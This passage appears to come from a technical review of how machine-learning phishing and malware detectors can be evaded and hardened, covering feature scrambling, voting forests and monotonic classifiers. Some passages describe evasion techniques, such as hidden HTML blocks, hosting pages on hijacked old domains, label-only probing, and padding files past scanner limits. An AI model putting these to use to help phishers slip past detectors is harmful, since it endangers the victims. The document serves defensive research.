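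The proposition is true, but it nearly restates its premise. Whether one low-cost change is enough depends on the classifier, so α has to be measured for each classifier. With all 30 features, the measured share was 31% at a cost of 1. Because this is below one half, the proposition does not limit the median, and the observed median of 2 is simply a measurement. The proposition limits the median only in the presentation-only set, where the share was 62%. The paper's claim that the median cannot exceed the lowest cost in any of the feature sets therefore goes further than its proof.

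It also doesn't rule out a better classifier that uses the same features. Suppose the three-feature detector keeps its features and their costs, but its weights change to 1 for the certificate, 1 for the anchors and 3 for domain age. The phishing page now starts at −5. Raising both surface features to +1 brings it only to −1, so the phisher has to raise domain age as well. The lowest-cost evasion raises domain age by one step and the surface features by two steps in total, for a cost of 6. That is twice the original cost, and more than the 4 units needed when domain age is the only feature.

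All four models in the study came from ordinary training, which rewards accuracy and ignores how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. All four had a median of 2, which is good evidence that switching from one ordinary model to another won't help much, but weak evidence about models whose training takes that difficulty into account, as some methods for decision trees do.

One of the paper's checks supports the same conclusion. Allagan and colleagues multiplied the surface costs by four, so that a surface step cost as much as an infrastructure step and more than an intermediate one. In the boosted-tree model they tested, the median cost rose from 2 to 8, but the three most edited features stayed the same and still accounted for 82% of the edits. Low cost can't explain the concentration in that case. The model relied so heavily on these features that changing them was still the best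 way to evade it, and a different training method might spread that reliance across more features.

### Old features and one-way edits

The collection was introduced in a 2012 paper, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes it. Rachmani tried to recompute the features for current sites and found that several no longer worked. The traffic feature relied on Alexa's ranking, which has closed, and Google no longer publishes PageRank. The traffic and PageRank features are two of the four examples of infrastructure features in the cost schedule. On a new collection of about 18,000 sites with 26 features, most of Rachmani's models reached between 90% and 92.5% accuracy, compared with 92% to 97% on the old one.

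The certificate feature is also out of date. Rachmani defines it as +1 only if the site uses HTTPS, the issuer is on a trusted list and the certificate is at least a year old. Allagan and colleagues class it as a quick fix, but an attacker with a new certificate would have to wait a year to meet the age rule. When they moved the feature to the intermediate group, the median cost for the eight-feature set rose from 2 to 3. With all 30 features it stayed at 2, because other low-cost ways to evade the detector remained, so the main result still holds. A current detector could hardly keep the one-year rule anyway. Rachmani checked the certificates of Google, Cisco, GitHub and GeoTrust, and all of them were due to expire in less than a year.

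The search also treats every feature as having three values, but in Rachmani's account, domain age, the DNS record and PageRank have only two, −1 and +1. The strict schedule forbids raising them to +1 but allows a step to 0, a value that no real site in the collection could have. This probably matters little for the full set, because the three most edited features have three values, but it could affect the smaller sets that depend on infrastructure.

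Allagan and colleagues are right that the minimal cost could only fall if their attacker could also add misleading content. But the search includes changes that may not be possible in practice, such as those half-steps. It also lets each feature change independently, whereas a single real edit, such as shortening a URL, can change many. The calculated cost could therefore be too low for some pages and too high for others.

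### Is page structure hard to change?

Song, Casas and Meo (2026) say in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* that page structure is a feature that is easy to edit in principle but hard to edit without spoiling the page for the victim. Their detector, SpecularNet, uses only the domain name and the tree of nested elements that makes up a page's HTML. It records each element's type, such as a form or an image, and the names of its attributes, but ignores the attributes' values and the visible text.

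A neural network condenses this tree towards its root and then rebuilds it. It is trained to rebuild legitimate pages accurately and phishing pages badly, so a large error in the rebuilt tree suggests phishing. A second, small network classifies the page from the pattern of errors, and the detector averages the two results.

The design has advantages on ordinary pages. Song and colleagues trained it on pages from 2021, and it reached 93.9% accuracy on a test set from 2023, at about 20 milliseconds per page. On 6,000 sites they collected in January 2026, accuracy fell to 81%, which is too low for a detector that works alone in a browser, though impressive for a model trained on pages almost five years older.

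Song and colleagues tested robustness with attacks from *SpacePhish*. On the Zenodo collection, the simple attack had no effect and the advanced one lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 94.4%. On δPhish, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.7% under the simple attack and to 73.5% under the advanced one. If these accuracy figures include unaltered legitimate pages, the advanced attack lowered the detection rate on δPhish by more than the 17-point drop in accuracy.

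Song and colleagues compare this with falls of up to 50% for earlier detectors and call SpecularNet robust. The comparison favours SpecularNet, but the attacks came from a framework built to fool detectors that use a different set of HTML features. An attacker who knew that SpecularNet used the element tree would choose other edits. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who fully know the model and can restructure the page without spoiling its appearance.

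Such an attacker may not need to redesign much. Hidden HTML blocks change the element tree while leaving the page looking the same to the victim. SpecularNet is poorly equipped to detect them, because a page often hides an element through the value of its style attribute, which the detector discards. Its rebuilding error is also an average over the elements it keeps, so a large hidden block copied from a legitimate site might lower that average, much as the sixty hidden links lowered the Northbank page's fraction of outside links. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and it might fail, since added elements also affect how the network processes the rest of the tree. But the results on δPhish show that being complicated doesn't make page structure hard to change.

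### When the phisher uses someone else's domain

Phishers can evade infrastructure features that seem safer, such as domain age, by putting the page on a domain that is already old. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains registered for abuse, distinguishes three kinds of phishing host: domains the attacker registered, legitimate websites the attacker broke into, and services that give customers an address under the provider's domain. The domain's history is the phisher's own only in the first case.

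Phishing pages on compromised domains and hosting services are common. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) examined 690,502 phishing domains collected over 39 months and classed 66.1% as registered by attackers and the rest as compromised. It excluded hosting services such as Blogspot, where a phisher can get an address like `usps-tracking-service.blogspot.com` without registering a domain. A detector that looks up `blogspot.com` would find an old, popular domain. The share of phishing pages on established domains could therefore be well above a third, especially as one hosting service can host many phishing pages but counts as one domain.

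*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) gives a lower figure for compromised domains, 10.7% of 1.52 million. It covers malicious domains in general and uses a stricter test, counting a domain as compromised only if it is at least three years old or among the 500,000 most popular. The study classifies the other 89.3% as created by attackers, and half of those were no more than 60 days old when security tools first flagged them. Domain age would have been a useful warning for most of the attacker-created domains.

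But a tenth of the attacker-created domains were more than 403 days old. These and the domains that were at least three years old made up at least 19% of the whole collection, and all of them would have passed the six-month age test in the old phishing dataset. According to the study, some of the domains it classified as compromised may instead have been deliberately aged. Such a mistake matters for working out who registered a domain, but a detector that checks only age would pass the domain either way.

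The phishing pages in δPhish come from compromised websites, which may also help explain why the URL-only random forest did so much worse on δPhish than on Zenodo, although the two collections differ in other ways.

Adding up a separate cost for each feature also stops making sense when a phisher breaks into an old site. If domain age, DNS record, traffic and PageRank all start at −1, raising them to +1 costs 32 units under the base schedule, well over the budget of 18, and is impossible under the strict schedule. A phisher who takes over an established site gets all four with a single break-in, which may be difficult or as easy as exploiting an outdated plugin. Some of the 17% to 19% of sites that Allagan and colleagues found impossible to disguise might evade detection this way.

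In the three-feature example, a phishing page on a hijacked site could start with +1 for both certificate and domain age, and −1 only for its links. Its sum would be 3 with the original weights, 3 with the weights that raised the evasion cost to 6, and 2 with a detector that used only domain age. All three detectors would accept the page before the phisher edited anything. Minimal evasion cost is measured only on pages that the detector initially catches, so it would exclude this one.

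A developer who relies on infrastructure features should therefore measure detection separately for attacker-registered domains, compromised sites and hosting services. This takes some work because blocklists often mix attacker-registered domains with compromised ones, as *INFERMAL* notes. Separate figures are especially important because blocklists are a weaker backup for compromised sites. Lim and colleagues found a median detection time of 86 days for compromised domains, compared with 16.3 days for attacker-registered domains.

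## Randomising or hiding the features

Dropping every feature that a phisher can easily change would leave many detectors with too little evidence. Another approach is to keep those features but make it hard to predict how an edit will affect the score. Researchers have tried scrambling the features before training, and training several models on different features.

### Building an operation chain

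Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, introduced a scrambling method that they call the Protective Operation Chain. It replaces the detector's features with new ones, each the result of a random formula that combines a few of the originals. The steps are:

1. Draw up to three of the original features at random.
2. Apply a random operation to each one: a logarithm, a sine, a cosine, a tangent or a power between −3 and 3.
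3. Join the results by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, again at random. The finished formula is one chain.
4. Repeat until there are 20 chains.
5. Calculate the chains for every page in the training data, and train the classifier on those values alone.

Many random formulas lose useful information, so Apruzzese and Subrahmanian tried about 100 sets of chains for each classifier and kept the set that worked best on unperturbed data.

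For the Northbank page, one chain might be the sine of the URL's length plus the square of the fraction of links leading to other domains. With a 51-character URL and a fraction of 0.8, the chain equals 0.67 + 0.64 = 1.31 (with the sine in radians). If the phisher shortens the URL to 20 characters, the chain rises to 1.55. At 22 characters it would be 0.63, and at 23 it would be −0.21. The phisher can no longer work out the safest length from knowing that phishing URLs tend to be long, and the URL's length may also appear in other chains that respond differently to the same change.

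The scrambling is weaker when features have only a few values. In the UCI collection, which Allagan and colleagues also used, every feature is −1, 0 or +1. The sine rises steadily over that range, so it doesn't hide the direction of a change. Cosines and squares give the same result for −1 and +1, so they erase the difference between a phishing value and a legitimate one.

### What scrambling gained and cost

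Apruzzese and Subrahmanian hardened 13 kinds of classifier on four datasets: UCI, δPhish, Mendeley (5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate pages) and their own LNU-Phish (7,861 phishing and 15,773 legitimate). Their simple attacks shorten the URL, add links to the phisher's own domain, or both. The complex attacks change a random 10% to 70% of the original features. In the main tests, they required every original feature to appear in at least one chain, so that any gain would come from the scrambling rather than from omitting the attacked features.

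They measured damage as the relative fall in the detection rate, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The table gives the average damage across the 13 classifiers before and after hardening. The second figure in each pair is the original damage minus the published improvement.

| Attack | LNU-Phish | δPhish | Mendeley | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter URL | 11.7% → 1.4% | 75.1% → 58.5% | 37.8% → 3.4% | 62.8% → 57.3% |
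| Added links | 24.4% → 13.2% | 21.4% → 43.4% | 30.3% → 6.2% | 27.0% → 11.4% |
| Both | 31.0% → 26.4% | 90.2% → 67.8% | 65.0% → 27.2% | 97.0% → 43.5% |
| Random 30% of features | 15.7% → 10.4% | 23.8% → 17.2% | 27.5% → 22.6% | 43.1% → 42.5% |
| Random 70% of features | 35.6% → 33.5% | 42.1% → 29.5% | 53.1% → 45.2% | 35.0% → 22.6% |

Hardening usually helped, but the gains were much smaller against random changes than against most of the simple attacks. On UCI, the average gain was at most one percentage point when the attacker changed 10% to 60% of the features.

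A developer would deploy only the best classifier, and its results varied more. On Mendeley, the best was extra trees, a relative of the random forest. After URL shortening, the original version caught 37% of the phishing pages and the hardened version caught 85%. On δPhish, the best was a boosted-tree model. Adding links to the phishing pages barely affected the original version, but half of the edited pages got past the hardened one. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian advise against using the method on that model, and suspect it fails because the phishing pages in δPhish come from compromised websites.

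The largest gains against the combined edits were on the Mendeley and UCI datasets. These datasets contain feature values but not the original pages, so the attacks on them were feature-space attacks. Yuan and colleagues, including Apruzzese, later described such evaluations as "of questionable value".

The drop in performance on ordinary traffic also depended on the dataset. The best F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, hardly changed on LNU-Phish and UCI. On Mendeley, the F1 of the extra trees classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.962. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 2.9%, so it would raise almost five times as many false alarms.

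On Mendeley, all 13 classifiers had a lower F1 after hardening. Logistic regression fell from 0.937 to 0.781, perhaps because a weighted sum can't undo sines and cosines, whereas decision trees can partly work around them. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian call the overall loss negligible because a statistical test found no significant difference across all 52 pairs of detectors, but that doesn't prove there is none.

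### Scrambling or dropping?

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian also explain the gains in a way that doesn't depend on secrecy. Suppose two yes-or-no features both equal 1 and a chain adds them together. An attacker who switches one off reverses that feature completely, but the chain only falls from 2 to 1. Whether this helps the defender depends on the retrained model. The attacker has to change both features if the model treats any total of at least 1 as suspicious, but only one if it requires a total of 2.

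In a separate experiment on LNU-Phish, leaving features out gave much more protection than scrambling alone. For the boosted-tree model, scrambling all 27 features only reduced the damage from the two simple edits combined from 18.5% to 16.4%. When the chains used just 19 of the features, the simple attacks had no effect, and the detection rate stayed at 83% or higher under every attack. The random draw had probably left out or neutralised the features that those edits change. A developer could drop such features deliberately, starting with those easiest for an attacker to change, without any scrambling.

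However, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 7.3%. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian consider this reasonable where attacks are likely. If one page in a thousand were phishing, a 7.3% rate would mean more than 70 false alarms for every phishing page caught, which is far too many for a browser.

Even in the main tests, some of the gain from "scrambling" could come from features that the formulas had in effect removed. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian acknowledge that a feature can appear in a chain and still have almost no influence, for example if the chain multiplies it by another feature that is usually zero. Squaring a UCI feature has a similar effect.

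### Forests that vote

In *Building Robust Phishing Detection System* (2020), Lee, Ye and colleagues tried to vary which features a detector relies on without replacing any of them. They trained 11 random forests on the same 51 URL and HTML features, but added noise to a different selection of features for each forest. They flipped yes-or-no values with a set probability and shifted numbers by a random amount within the feature's original range. Noise makes a feature less useful for telling phishing from legitimate pages, so the forest relies more on the others.

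In ten of the forests, Lee and colleagues added noise to 15 or 19 features, including at least five of the ten most important. In the eleventh, they added it to the top ten only. They then either picked one forest at random for each page or took a majority vote of all 11.

Their attacker edits half of the phishing pages in the test set, replacing 20 feature values on each with those of a legitimate page. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches all phishing with no false alarms.

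| Features the attacker copies | Ordinary forest | One forest picked at random | Vote of 11 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Top 20 of one model | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| 20 most often important across 11 models | – | 0.932 | 0.950 |

Picking a forest at random leaves the attacker unsure which one will be used, but it did hardly better than the ordinary forest against an attack on one model's top features. Having the forests vote did much better, although voting involves no randomness once the forests are built. This suggests that most of the benefit came from making the attacker fool several models, and little from the attacker's uncertainty.

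With the threshold set so that about 90% of alarms were correct, the vote caught around 90% of all phishing pages under each attack. Half of the pages were unedited, so it must have caught roughly 80% or more of the edited ones. The ordinary forest caught about 55% of all phishing pages under the top-20 attack. Its score in the table would have been 0.694 instead of 0.892 if the attacker had edited every page. Lee and colleagues tested the vote only with half of the pages edited.

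They also tested what happens when an attacker learns which features a noisy forest relies on. A single forest with noise in the top ten features scored 0.987 without an attack and still performed well when the attacker targeted the features the ordinary forest relied on most. When the attacker instead targeted the features the noisy forest relied on most, its score fell to 0.791, below the ordinary forest's score under the equivalent attack. The method also didn't help a support vector machine, where noise reduced clean performance without adding robustness.

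### Attackers who can probe the detector

Neither evaluation includes an attacker who queries the finished detector and uses its answers to choose edits. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian describe attackers who know anywhere from none to all of the original features, but none of the attackers they tested knows the chains. Lee and colleagues go further, since some of their attackers know how the defender makes the forests, and one has a copy of a deployed forest. But none searches for edits that evade six of the 11 forests, and they leave attacks based on the system's output to future work.

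This gap matters because a phisher who can query the detector doesn't need to know the chains. The 30-query attack by Montaruli and colleagues needed only the score. On the Northbank page, a phisher can try a 23-character URL if a 20-character one fails. Scrambling might slow the search, because an edit that lowers the score on its own could raise it when combined with another. Neither study measures how much scrambling slows the search.

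The minimal evasion cost would be a useful way to test whether the chains protect against an attacker who can probe freely. The search that Allagan and colleagues used needs only the classifier's label for each altered set of features, so it would work just as well on a scrambled detector. Scrambling doesn't raise the cost of any edit, but it could force the phisher to make more of them. A median cost well above the 2 units they found for ordinary models would be good evidence that the chains do protect against such an attacker.

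No later study appears to have attacked the Protective Operation Chain in this way. The closest evidence comes from malware detection. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four defences that switch between models or regenerate them, as well as voting systems and an adversarially trained network. Their attacker saw only the label, and kept changing randomly chosen features to match harmless programs until the malware passed or the queries ran out. On average across all the defences, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on one Android collection, 90.3% on another, and 69% on a Windows collection.

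A veto, which flags a program if any of its models does, was among the defences that best resisted the attack, but it also raised many false alarms. Rashid and Such altered feature values rather than working programs, and phishing features differ from malware features, so the attack's success rates may not carry over to phishing detectors. The same logic still applies to them, because the attacker never has to work out which model gave the answer.

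Secrecy is also harder to maintain on a user's device. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian expect the chains to hinder the kind of reverse engineering that Liang and colleagues carried out on Chrome's filter. But a filter on the user's computer has to calculate its chains there, and researchers who could read Chrome's weights from memory could probably have read the formulas too. The operator of a detector on a server can keep the formulas private and restrict queries. Allagan and colleagues accept that strict query limits could keep more phishing sites from evading detection.

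### Drawing new chains

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian argue that an attacker who works out the chains will have to start again whenever the detector is retrained, because developers can draw new chains each time. Developers already have to retrain phishing detectors regularly because phishing changes. The approach looks practical, since when they drew 1,000 sets of chains for the boosted-tree model on LNU-Phish without selecting the best, the detection rate stayed above 98% and the false-positive rate below 1%, excluding outliers.

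The new chains may arrive too late, though. Few phishing campaigns last more than three days, so a monthly update would rarely stop one that had already got past the detector.

Old evasions might also work against new chains, because both sets use the same original features. Morphence, one of the malware defences that Rashid and Such tested, regenerates its models after a fixed number of queries, but attackers could still evade it after passing that number. However, Morphence derives all its models from a single base model, and two random sets of chains may have less in common. A developer could check by collecting pages that evade one set of chains and counting how many also evade the next.

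## Constraining the score so that added content cannot lower it

Phishers can keep trying edits against scrambled features and voting forests until one works. A monotonic classifier's phishing score can never fall when chosen features increase, so it can stop attacks that only add content, however many edits the phisher tries. Most measurements of how much this constraint worsens performance on ordinary samples come from malware detection.

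### The guarantee and its proof

Let x be a page's feature vector and f(x) its phishing score, and suppose the detector flags a page when the score is at least t. Let J be the set of features that the developer constrains. The classifier is monotonic in J if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i in J and x_i = x′_i for every other feature.

Suppose the detector catches a page, so f(x) ≥ t, and the phisher then adds content that raises some of the features in J and leaves the others unchanged. Then f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, so the detector still catches the page. This holds however much the phisher adds, even if the phisher knows every weight. The robust detection rate against such additions therefore equals the ordinary detection rate.

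Because the proof is about feature values and phishers edit pages, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) also requires that no edit the attacker can make lowers any feature. If an added link lowers even one, the guarantee no longer applies.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a detector counts the suspicious signs (s) and benign links (b) on a page, computes the score 2s − 0.5b, and flags the page if the score is 3 or more. Setting the weight of b to 0 makes the score monotonic.

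| Page | s | b | Score with 2s − 0.5b | Score with 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing page | 3 | 2 | 5, caught | 6, caught |
| Same page with five more benign links | 3 | 7 | 2.5, missed | 6, caught |
| Original page with two suspicious signs removed | 1 | 2 | 1, missed | 2, missed |
| Legitimate page | 2 | 10 | −1, passes | 4, false alarm |

The five added links do not change the monotonic version's score, but this version wrongly flags a legitimate page that the original model passed easily. An attacker can still evade both models by removing suspicious signs from a phishing page.

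Raising the monotonic model's threshold to 5 would clear the legitimate page and still catch the phishing page, which scores 6. But the detector would miss a phishing page with two suspicious signs and no benign links, which the original model caught with a score of 4. In the monotonic model, that page and the legitimate page both score 4, so no threshold can separate them.

### Building a monotonic classifier

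In a logistic regression, the developer forbids negative weights on the chosen features during training. Setting negative weights to zero afterwards, as in the example, is a poor substitute, because the other weights and the threshold were fitted with those negative weights in place.

In boosted trees, the constraint applies to each split. Suppose a tree splits on whether a page has at least eight links to other domains. Pages with eight or more must receive at least as high a value as otherwise identical pages with fewer. The XGBoost library enforces this by setting bounds at each split and passing them down to later splits. The final score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so if no tree's output falls when links are added, the score can't fall either. The developer only has to specify a direction for each feature.

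A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Constraining only the last layer isn't enough, because an added feature can still lower a value in an earlier layer. Herzog and colleagues tried this on an Android malware detector. Their strongest attack still succeeded every time, and the detector's F1 on ordinary apps fell from 37.5 to 17.5 (out of 100). With non-negative weights in every layer, no attack succeeded, but F1 was only 13.1.

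### Choosing a direction for each feature

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features by which changes are easy for an attacker. If a yes-or-no feature is easy to switch on but hard to switch off, the model may only raise the score when the feature is switched on. If it is easy to switch off but hard to switch on, the model may lower the score when it is switched on. A feature that is hard to change either way is safe to use, and one that is easy to change both ways must be removed.

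A monotonic classifier can use benign evidence that attackers can't easily fake. Incer and colleagues, for example, treat a digital signature from a trusted company as evidence that a program is benign, because attackers can easily remove a signature but should find it very hard to obtain one for malware.

The table applies the same reasoning to the Northbank features.

| Feature | What the phisher can easily do | Treatment |
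|---|---|---|
| Domain less than 30 days old | Nothing quickly, except use someone else's domain | Keep |
| Measurable visitor traffic | Lose it | Keep, and let traffic lower the score |
| Password field | Add one | Keep, and let it only raise the score |
| Phrase "branch opening hours" | Add or remove it | Drop |
| More than one extra part before the domain | Add or remove parts | Drop |
| Hyphen in the domain | Choose either when registering | Drop |
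| Fraction of links leading to other domains | Raise or lower it | Replace with a count |

The last row matters because adding content can lower a ratio. Gimenez and colleagues give an example from malware detection, where a feature measures the proportion of a particular byte among a program's readable strings. An attacker may struggle to remove existing strings, but can lower the proportion by adding strings made of other bytes. The sixty hidden links lowered a ratio on the Northbank page in the same way. Added content can also lower an average, but not a count, a maximum or a yes-or-no record of whether something is present.

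Incer and colleagues turned counts into yes-or-no features with thresholds at powers of two, such as "opened at least 32 files". For Northbank's sixteen outside links, the features for at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 links would all be on, and adding links could never switch them off.

Suppose the count contributes the same 1.2 as the original fraction, and the other weights stay the same. Dropping the two URL features lowers z from 2.1 to 0.7 and the score from 0.89 to 0.67. The detector still catches the page, and the hidden links and hidden phrase cannot change that. However, the count is the same for a news page with sixteen outside links among two hundred and a phishing page with sixteen among twenty. The ratio captured that difference, so the developer now needs another way to capture it.

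Even count features are safe only if the extraction program reads the whole page. If it stops after a fixed number of characters, a phisher can push the suspicious content past the limit by adding text above it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) mention in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that lengthening a PDF to 7,050,000 bytes could get it past Gmail's malware scanner, possibly because the scanner had a similar limit.

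### What the constraint cost malware detectors

Incer and colleagues tested their method on more than a million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. Their rules left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. They compared monotonic boosted trees trained on these features with ordinary boosted trees trained on the full set. For each of five dates, they trained both models on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000.

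On average, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic model detected 61.9% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The gap in detection averaged about 13 percentage points and ranged from 8 to 20 depending on the date. Incer and colleagues call this gap the cost of security, but it combines the effects of the constraint and of discarding half the features. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

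Running both models, and flagging a program if either one did, recovered most of the lost detection. One such pair detected 72.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. On unaltered malware, it did almost as well as the ordinary model alone. The monotonic model detected 55.9% of malware by itself, and no amount of added content could hide those programs. An attacker might still get the remaining 17% past the ordinary model. To keep the combined false-positive rate low, both models had to use stricter thresholds than they would alone.

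Microsoft uses monotonic models in a similar way. It added them to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues. Because monotonic models detect less malware overall, Microsoft runs them alongside ordinary ones. One monotonic model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is good evidence that the models are useful in practice, but it doesn't show what share of attacks they stop.

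Microsoft's experience also shows that an assumption about attackers can fail. Some criminals impersonate legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates for signing their malware, and the LockerGoga ransomware carried such a signature. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates. Incer and colleagues accepted signatures only from well-known companies with no malware in the training data, which is safer than accepting any valid certificate but still relies on attackers not obtaining one of those companies' signatures. Domain age poses the same problem for phishing detectors that let it lower the score, because a phisher can break into an old website.

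### The features matter more than the constraint

Gimenez and colleagues show what happens when a monotonic model uses unsuitable features. They trained some detectors on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, and others on 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught.

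The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of programs that the detector caught under every attack.

| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
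| 40 chosen features | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On EMBER, the constraint reduced accuracy and didn't improve robustness, because the attacks could lower many of the features. With the chosen features, ordinary models were already almost as robust as the monotonic one and far more accurate. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. But the attacks were run without knowledge of the models' internals and for only 60 seconds each, so the 98.5% robustness might not hold against a more determined attacker. The monotonic model's 100% robustness is proven, as long as attackers can't lower the 40 features.

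They also prove that for any detector that resists a certain set of edits, there are new features on which a monotonic classifier gives the same results. A simple version of the proof uses the detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. By assumption, none of the edits can turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature can never fall, and a classifier that just repeats it is monotonic. The published proof uses the score instead. The verdict is the safer choice because robustness only keeps the score above the threshold, so the score itself could still fall.

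The result means that requiring a monotonic classifier doesn't exclude any robust detector, provided the developer can choose the features freely. It doesn't provide a way to find those features, because the argument starts with a detector that is already robust.

ERDALT, a method that Gimenez and colleagues built on this idea, is meant to learn the features from examples of attacks. It records how each attack changes the feature values, then learns weighted combinations of features that those changes can't lower. A monotonic network makes the final decision. If malware swaps one function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is a safe feature. Similarly, if a phisher replaces links to the bank with dead links, a combined count of outside and dead links would not change.

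On EMBER, ERDALT resisted every attack for 96% of programs, with an AUC of 93.0%. The figures were 82% and 91.6% for an ordinary neural network, and 71.5% and 87.4% for a monotonic network without the learned combinations. ERDALT's guarantee covers only the changes in its examples and assumes that an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program. Ratios break this assumption too, because adding one link changes the fraction of outside links more on a short page than on a long one.

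### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, an Android malware detector, to lose less accuracy. An ordinary neural network adds up the contributions of an app's features, so many harmless features can cancel out a few malicious ones. MalSets turns each feature separately into 200 non-negative numbers, then keeps only the largest number in each of the 200 positions across all features (max-pooling). The score is a weighted sum of these maximums, with non-negative weights.

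Suppose two features have values of 0.2 and 0.9 at one position. If the attacker adds fifty features with a value of 0, the maximum stays at 0.9, but the average falls from 0.55 to about 0.02. Since additions cannot lower a maximum, only the final weights need a constraint. The network that processes each feature can have negative weights, which gives it more freedom to learn.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from Google Play over 30 months, with five attacks that inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the whole model. The next table compares the F1 of several detectors with and without monotonicity constraints on unattacked apps.

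| Type of model | F1 without constraint | F1 with constraint | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| Max-pooling network (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets is by far the best monotonic detector in this comparison and outperformed ten of the twelve existing detectors tested, most of which have no protection against additions. But the constraint still lowers its F1 by a fifth, only slightly less than it lowers the linear model's. Much of MalSets' advantage comes from starting with a better unconstrained model. That model is better partly because it reads features with a text encoder, which can handle features that never appeared in the training data, whereas the other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000.

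The benefit of the constraint also depends on what the defender does after an attack. In one test, the attacker disguised every malicious app, and the defender labelled 400 apps a month and retrained. The unconstrained version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7, slightly below MalSets' 38.4. When the attacker edited each app further to keep it from being chosen for labelling, F1 fell to 30.3.

Herzog and colleagues also describe a limit of all monotonic detectors. If a harmless sample contains all the features of a malicious one, its score must be at least as high, so the detector can't catch the malicious sample without also flagging the harmless one. This happens when malware differs from harmless apps only in what it lacks.

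### When attackers can delete as well as add

The guarantee does not cover deletions, which can matter considerably, as the PDF study by Chen and colleagues shows. A PDF file has a tree structure, with main branches for its pages, its metadata and the actions it performs on opening. The researchers trained neural networks to keep classifying a malicious file as malicious after an attacker inserted or deleted content in a limited number of branches.

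The training method calculates an upper bound on the error that any permitted edit could cause, and reduces that bound along with the ordinary error. For many files, one can then prove that no permitted edit will succeed. The table gives the share of malicious test files with such a proof.

| Model | False-positive rate | Insertions in one branch | Insertions anywhere | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches |
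|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Monotonic boosted trees (100 trees) | 1.78% | 99% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Network trained for one-branch edits | 0.56% | 92% | 0% | 99.7% | 85% |
| Network trained for one-branch edits and unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 59% |

The monotonic model resisted insertions almost perfectly but did far worse against deletions than an ordinary network, probably because all its evidence against a file comes from features that are present, and deleting a branch can remove most of them. An ordinary network can also use the absence of normal content as evidence. The monotonic model had about 25 times the ordinary network's false-positive rate, although it still classified 99% of files correctly.

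Chen and colleagues then let attackers make any edits. One attack changed feature values directly and got every malicious file past the monotonic models with at most 15 changes. But when the researchers made the same changes to real PDFs, none of the files was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the harmful code. An existing attack that edited real files and checked whether they still worked was also ineffective against the monotonic model.

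They then designed an adaptive attack on the monotonic model that moved the harmful code to a different place in the file, where it would still run, and deleted the traces that the detector relied on. It got every file past the model with at most ten feature changes. The model's earlier success had depended on attackers not yet knowing how to delete those traces without breaking the harmful code. The network trained for both one-branch edits and unlimited insertions also faced an attack designed for it, and still caught 44% of the files after three weeks.

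Another test started with a harmless PDF and inserted malicious code from 250 infected files. The monotonic model detected 48.8% of the resulting files, while the ordinary network detected none. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because the detector correctly accepted the original file, and adding malicious content can raise the score without pushing it over the threshold. A phishing form placed on a hacked business website poses much the same problem.

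### Limiting what cheap features can do

Monotonicity is one of five properties in Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. The properties are global, meaning that they hold for every possible input and not only for the samples in a test set. This is useful in security, where attackers keep producing samples unlike the old ones. The other four properties limit what an attacker can gain from changing features, whichever way they move:

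- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature can move the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- **High confidence:** if the detector gives a sample a score of at least 0.98, changing a cheap feature can't make it pass.
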